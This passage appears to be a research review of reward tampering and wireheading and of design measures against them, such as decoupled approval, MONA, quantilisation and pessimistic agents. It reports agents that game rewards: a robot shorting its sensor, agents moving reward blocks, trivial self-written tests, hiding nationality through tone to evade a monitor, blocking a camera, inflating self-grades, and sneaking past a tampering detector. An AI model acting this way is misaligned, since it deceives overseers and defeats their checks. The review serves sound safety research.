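Optimism can do less harm when the horizon is short. Brunnermeier and Parker prove this for a model of saving over a lifetime, in which an optimist spends slightly too much for most of their life and then has to cut spending significantly at the end. As the lifetime grows longer, the optimal beliefs and spending at any given age approach the accurate ones. The result doesn't extend to agents that control their reward directly, such as a reinforcement learner with a delusion box or a model that can always write a top grade. For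 these agents, the length of the horizon cancels out of the comparison.

Brunnermeier and Parker also conjecture that people who face the same problem repeatedly will judge its probabilities better, because the losses from a mistake would add up. They note that weather forecasters and professional bookmakers predict very accurately, but that repetition doesn't seem to be the reason.

| Condition | What supports it | How to test it in a machine |
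|---|---|---|
| The planner is stronger than the belief-former | Argument | Strengthen the planner in stages while keeping the belief-former fixed, and compare its beliefs with the truth |
| The belief itself earns reward | Proof in economic models | Reward either the true result or the agent's belief about it, and keep everything else the same |
| The agent can influence the signal | Proof that it gains nothing without a causal path, if the diagram is complete | Block the influence in a random half of the runs |
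| Correction is late or rare | One experiment on 200 people; argument for machines | Vary the delay before the agent learns the result separately from the chance that it learns it at all |
| The task is ambiguous | Experiments on people; one unclear result in language models | Compare clear and ambiguous tasks on which honest accuracy is the same |
| The horizon is short | Proof for one model of saving | Vary how many later decisions depend on the belief |

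Experimenters could also improve the earlier test for false belief, in which a model that grades its own work decides whether to revise it, by penalizing bad decisions more heavily and continuing training. If the model really believes its inflated grade, its decisions should start out poor, and the grade should fall as training corrects the belief. If it decides well from the start but still gives itself full marks, it doesn't believe the grade it reports.

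## Which design measures help, and by how much?

An agent gains from a false belief in its own success only if something rewards the belief. Rewarding the true state of the world instead would remove this incentive, but any reward has to reach the agent through a sensor, a program or a person's judgement, and the agent may be able to influence any of these. Most proposed measures try to keep the reward accurate, and only a few affect what the agent believes.

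Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learner's world. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Their version, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function for each state:

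R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)),

where R(s) is the intended reward in state s and R̂(s) is the observed reward. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, Cₛ turns every reward into 1, and elsewhere it changes nothing.

### Why every agent needs an assumption

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it gets than an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. They prove that if any intended reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

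The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the intended reward is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s) and the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same in both, so if it earns an intended reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. A robot's observed rewards can't show whether leaving the shower to bake cakes is an improvement, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

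Limiting the corruption to a few states is not enough, even in the easy worlds that Everitt and colleagues consider, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states are good. A standard reinforcement learner may still settle in a corrupt state because the observed reward is highest there. An agent that treats the reward only as evidence of what the designer wants can do just as badly, because it has no way to find out which states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 99% of the available reward.

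### Hearing about a state from elsewhere

The robot learns the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so nothing can contradict the false reading. Decoupled feedback, which comes from somewhere the state cannot influence, removes this obstacle. Suppose the robot can visit three places, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and knows that at most one of them corrupts what it hears:

| Where the robot is | Reward it hears for the kitchen | Reward it hears for the hall | Reward it hears for the shower |
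|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A standard learner receives a report only about the place it is in. It gets 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower, and any one of these could be false. A robot that receives the whole table has three reports about the shower, two giving 0 and one giving 1. At most one place is corrupt, so the majority must be right and the shower is worth 0.

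Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the intended reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. A supervisor's careful evaluations in the laboratory could meet the first condition. Stories about how people live could meet the second, because the agent can encounter them in many states and they can describe almost any situation. Watching a person act is less reliable, since an action mostly reveals the value of states close to the current one.

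The proof guarantees learning in finite time, but the bound is very loose because the agent explores at random. For 25 states and four actions, where getting from any state to any other takes at most five steps in expectation, the bound is about 330 billion steps.

The result also covers only errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. It doesn't cover a supervisor who wrongly believes that showering is valuable, because that supervisor will give the same wrong answer everywhere. And the result assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if that information is corrupt too, or if the agent changes the corruption by building a delusion box.

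### Settling for a good reward

When decoupled feedback is unavailable, the agent can be designed not to seek the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent, proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the easy worlds, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold limits the average loss to about 6% of the maximum reward.

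Everitt and colleagues tested quantilising agents on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.009. The best quantilising agent also observed 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.77. Its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there. With only one good tile, quantilising agents' average true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

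### Asking about one action while taking another

Simulations normally deliver the reward by a route that the agent cannot alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a three-dimensional simulation that instead stores the reward in the positions of two blocks. The agent can push or carry the blocks, which changes the reward it receives. Moving one block corrupts the next reward reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings. The experimenters record the intended reward separately and use it only to evaluate the agent.

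*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this platform to test a method that combines approval with decoupling. With approval, a supervisor scores how good an action would be overall, including its later effects, so the agent needs to maximise only its next score. With decoupling, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. It learns only from that score.

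Suppose the supervisor scores cleaning 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives. A standard learner receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner that carries out each action half the time receives an extra 5 on average, whichever action it queries. Its average scores are 6 for cleaning and 5 for tampering, so cleaning leads by 1, as it would without corruption.

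For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the general argument is short. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of the queried action k, and let c be the corruption caused by the action taken. Since c is independent of k, and the average of ∇log π(k | s) is zero, c drops out of the expected update:

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)].

In the main test, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever wrong by more than 10:

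| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, using Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, using Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, using policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, using policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
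| Reward the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is a fair estimate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate and lost about 7% of the return, while with Q-learning it lost about 20%.

Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval instead of reward, before decoupling was added. Approval agents had no reason to seek out the blocks, and they tampered only when their route to the apples passed some. But approval also contains more information than reward, so we can't attribute all of that improvement to the shorter horizon. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half.

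The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the intended reward, so the results are weak evidence of how well people could do the job. People may find it hard to judge an action the agent never took. The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. That assumption fails for an action that specifically raises its own score, such as persuading a supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues accept that the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't strictly hold in REALab either.

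### Approving plans before seeing their results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied a similar idea to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, whereas a MONA agent maximises only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must judge whether the action looks sensible, without seeing how it turns out. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick now that will raise its reward at a later step.

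In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same feedback. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

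In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. Nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

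A third experiment used a grid in which the agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera would end the episode after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push two boxes into the hole. An agent with a long planning horizon learned to do this, but a MONA agent didn't.

The protection depends on approval not being based on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the reward hacking returned.

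MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. This fits the REALab results, where approval agents that happened to be next to the blocks tampered with them. Because the overseer must see the point of each action, MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring a more sensible first step.

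### Treating the reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses the observed reward as evidence about the designer's unknown utility function. In the earlier chess example, an agent could lose on purpose, fix its sensor at +1 and conclude that losing was good. To prevent this, the proposal includes a rule that limits which actions the agent may consider.

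The agent has two ways to predict a reward. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, taking into account the condition of its sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that the designer's utility function really gives s the value r. The self-delusion function dₛ describes how the sensor distorts the reward, and if it distorts nothing, the two predictions should agree. An action is "consistency preserving" if

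B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

In the chess example, the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. With a working sensor, it therefore expects to observe +1 after a loss with probability 1/3, and the action passes. With the sensor fixed at +1, B is 1 while C is still 1/3, so the agent may not choose that action. For every action that passes, the formula for its value reduces to

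V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u C(u) × u(s),

where u is a possible utility function and C(u) is its present probability. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by changing it.

The agent can still learn from a reward when it arrives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

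The designer has to give the agent matching predictions B and C, but doesn't have to list the ways of tampering. The proof also assumes that at least one permitted action exists and that sensors don't break by accident, and covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Some distortions pass the test. For instance, a sensor stuck at 0 goes unnoticed in a neutral position because both hypotheses predict 0 there. More seriously, an agent that fails to predict that an action will break its sensor will get B wrong and may allow the action.

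In a toy test with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, a standard agent always chose a state whose sensor reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent inferred C from two states known to be undistorted. Under most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states with working sensors. The paper doesn't test whether the method scales to an agent that learns its own description of the world.

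### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how the agent plans when it is uncertain, whereas the measures so far change the feedback or how the agent learns from it. Their agent adds world models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

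This gives the agent a reason not to test whether tampering pays. In Cohen's magic-display example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the distal model, in which reward follows the display, and 0.4 to the proximal one, in which it follows the camera. The agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.7 per step by working. It could try the paper with a 1 on it for one step, while the display shows 0.4, and then do whatever pays best:

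| Plan | Total if the distal model is true | Total if the proximal model is true | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Try the paper once | 69.7 | 100 | 81.8 | 69.7 |

An agent that maximises the average runs the test, because what it learns may be worth 30. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers both models and keeps working to avoid a possible loss of 0.3. But if it gave the proximal model a probability above 0.95, it would ignore the distal one and use the paper. Ordinary work never shows which model is right, so the outcome depends on the agent's initial probabilities.

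Such an agent explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. The agent hands over a decision when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst-case estimate. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause it. The designer doesn't have to name the event, but this result offers no protection once the mentor has caused it.

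The agent is an idealisation whose beliefs are, in general, intractable to compute. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### What happens to the agent's beliefs

| Measure | Link it protects | Main cost | Effect on the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from other states | From the supervisor's judgement to the observed reward | Feedback from several places, and long exploration | None; the agent must already know where it is |
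| Quantilisation | None in particular; it weakens the pressure on all of them | Some observed reward, and erratic results | None |
| Decoupled approval | From the supervisor's judgement to the observed reward | 7% to 20% of the return in REALab | None |
| MONA | Any link that takes several steps to corrupt | Strategies that the overseer can't foresee | Removes the gain from corrupting them for a later reward |
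| Value reinforcement learning | From the observed reward to the agent's idea of its goal | Some actions, and the work of matching two predictions | Protects beliefs about values, but not about the world |
| Pessimism | Any link that nobody has yet broken | Exploration and heavy computation | Leaves the agent unsure how its reward arises |

An honest reward removes the gain from a false belief but doesn't make the belief accurate. In the self-grading experiments, Llama still inflated its summaries' grades when the grades no longer affected its reward. A cleaning robot with a photograph over its lens could receive perfect approval for every action and still believe that the floor was clean. It would need evidence from a source other than its camera to correct that belief.

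### Checking the agent's claims

An independent check can supply that evidence, as the database check did in the customer-service tests, much like a report from a safe state. A second language model offers less protection if it sees only what the first has written. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes systems in which one model repeatedly revises its work to raise the score another model gives it. The score can keep rising while the true quality falls.

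Developers can also build checks for particular tricks into the reward. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) added checks for two ways of breaking the required format in medical question-answering. This reduced both in two 3-billion-parameter models, while accuracy remained good. *IR³* (2026) proposes a more general repair. It estimates the reward that a trained model seems to be pursuing, separates the part that reflects hacking, and retrains the model on the rest. Both approaches depend on someone recognising the trick, and *IR³* could penalise good behaviour if it misclassified a useful feature as hacking.

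Training against a check can also teach an agent to evade it. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector caught every case in an agent that had not trained against it. When they used the detector's output as a penalty during training, the agent learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, so that training does not reward the agent for fooling it.

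A check can't correct an agent's beliefs if the agent never sees the result, though. Developers could show the agent the result but leave it out of the reward. The probe that prompted agents to review their work used roughly this approach. An agent that wanted to appear successful might still ignore the result, but one that was honestly mistaken could use it to finish the task.
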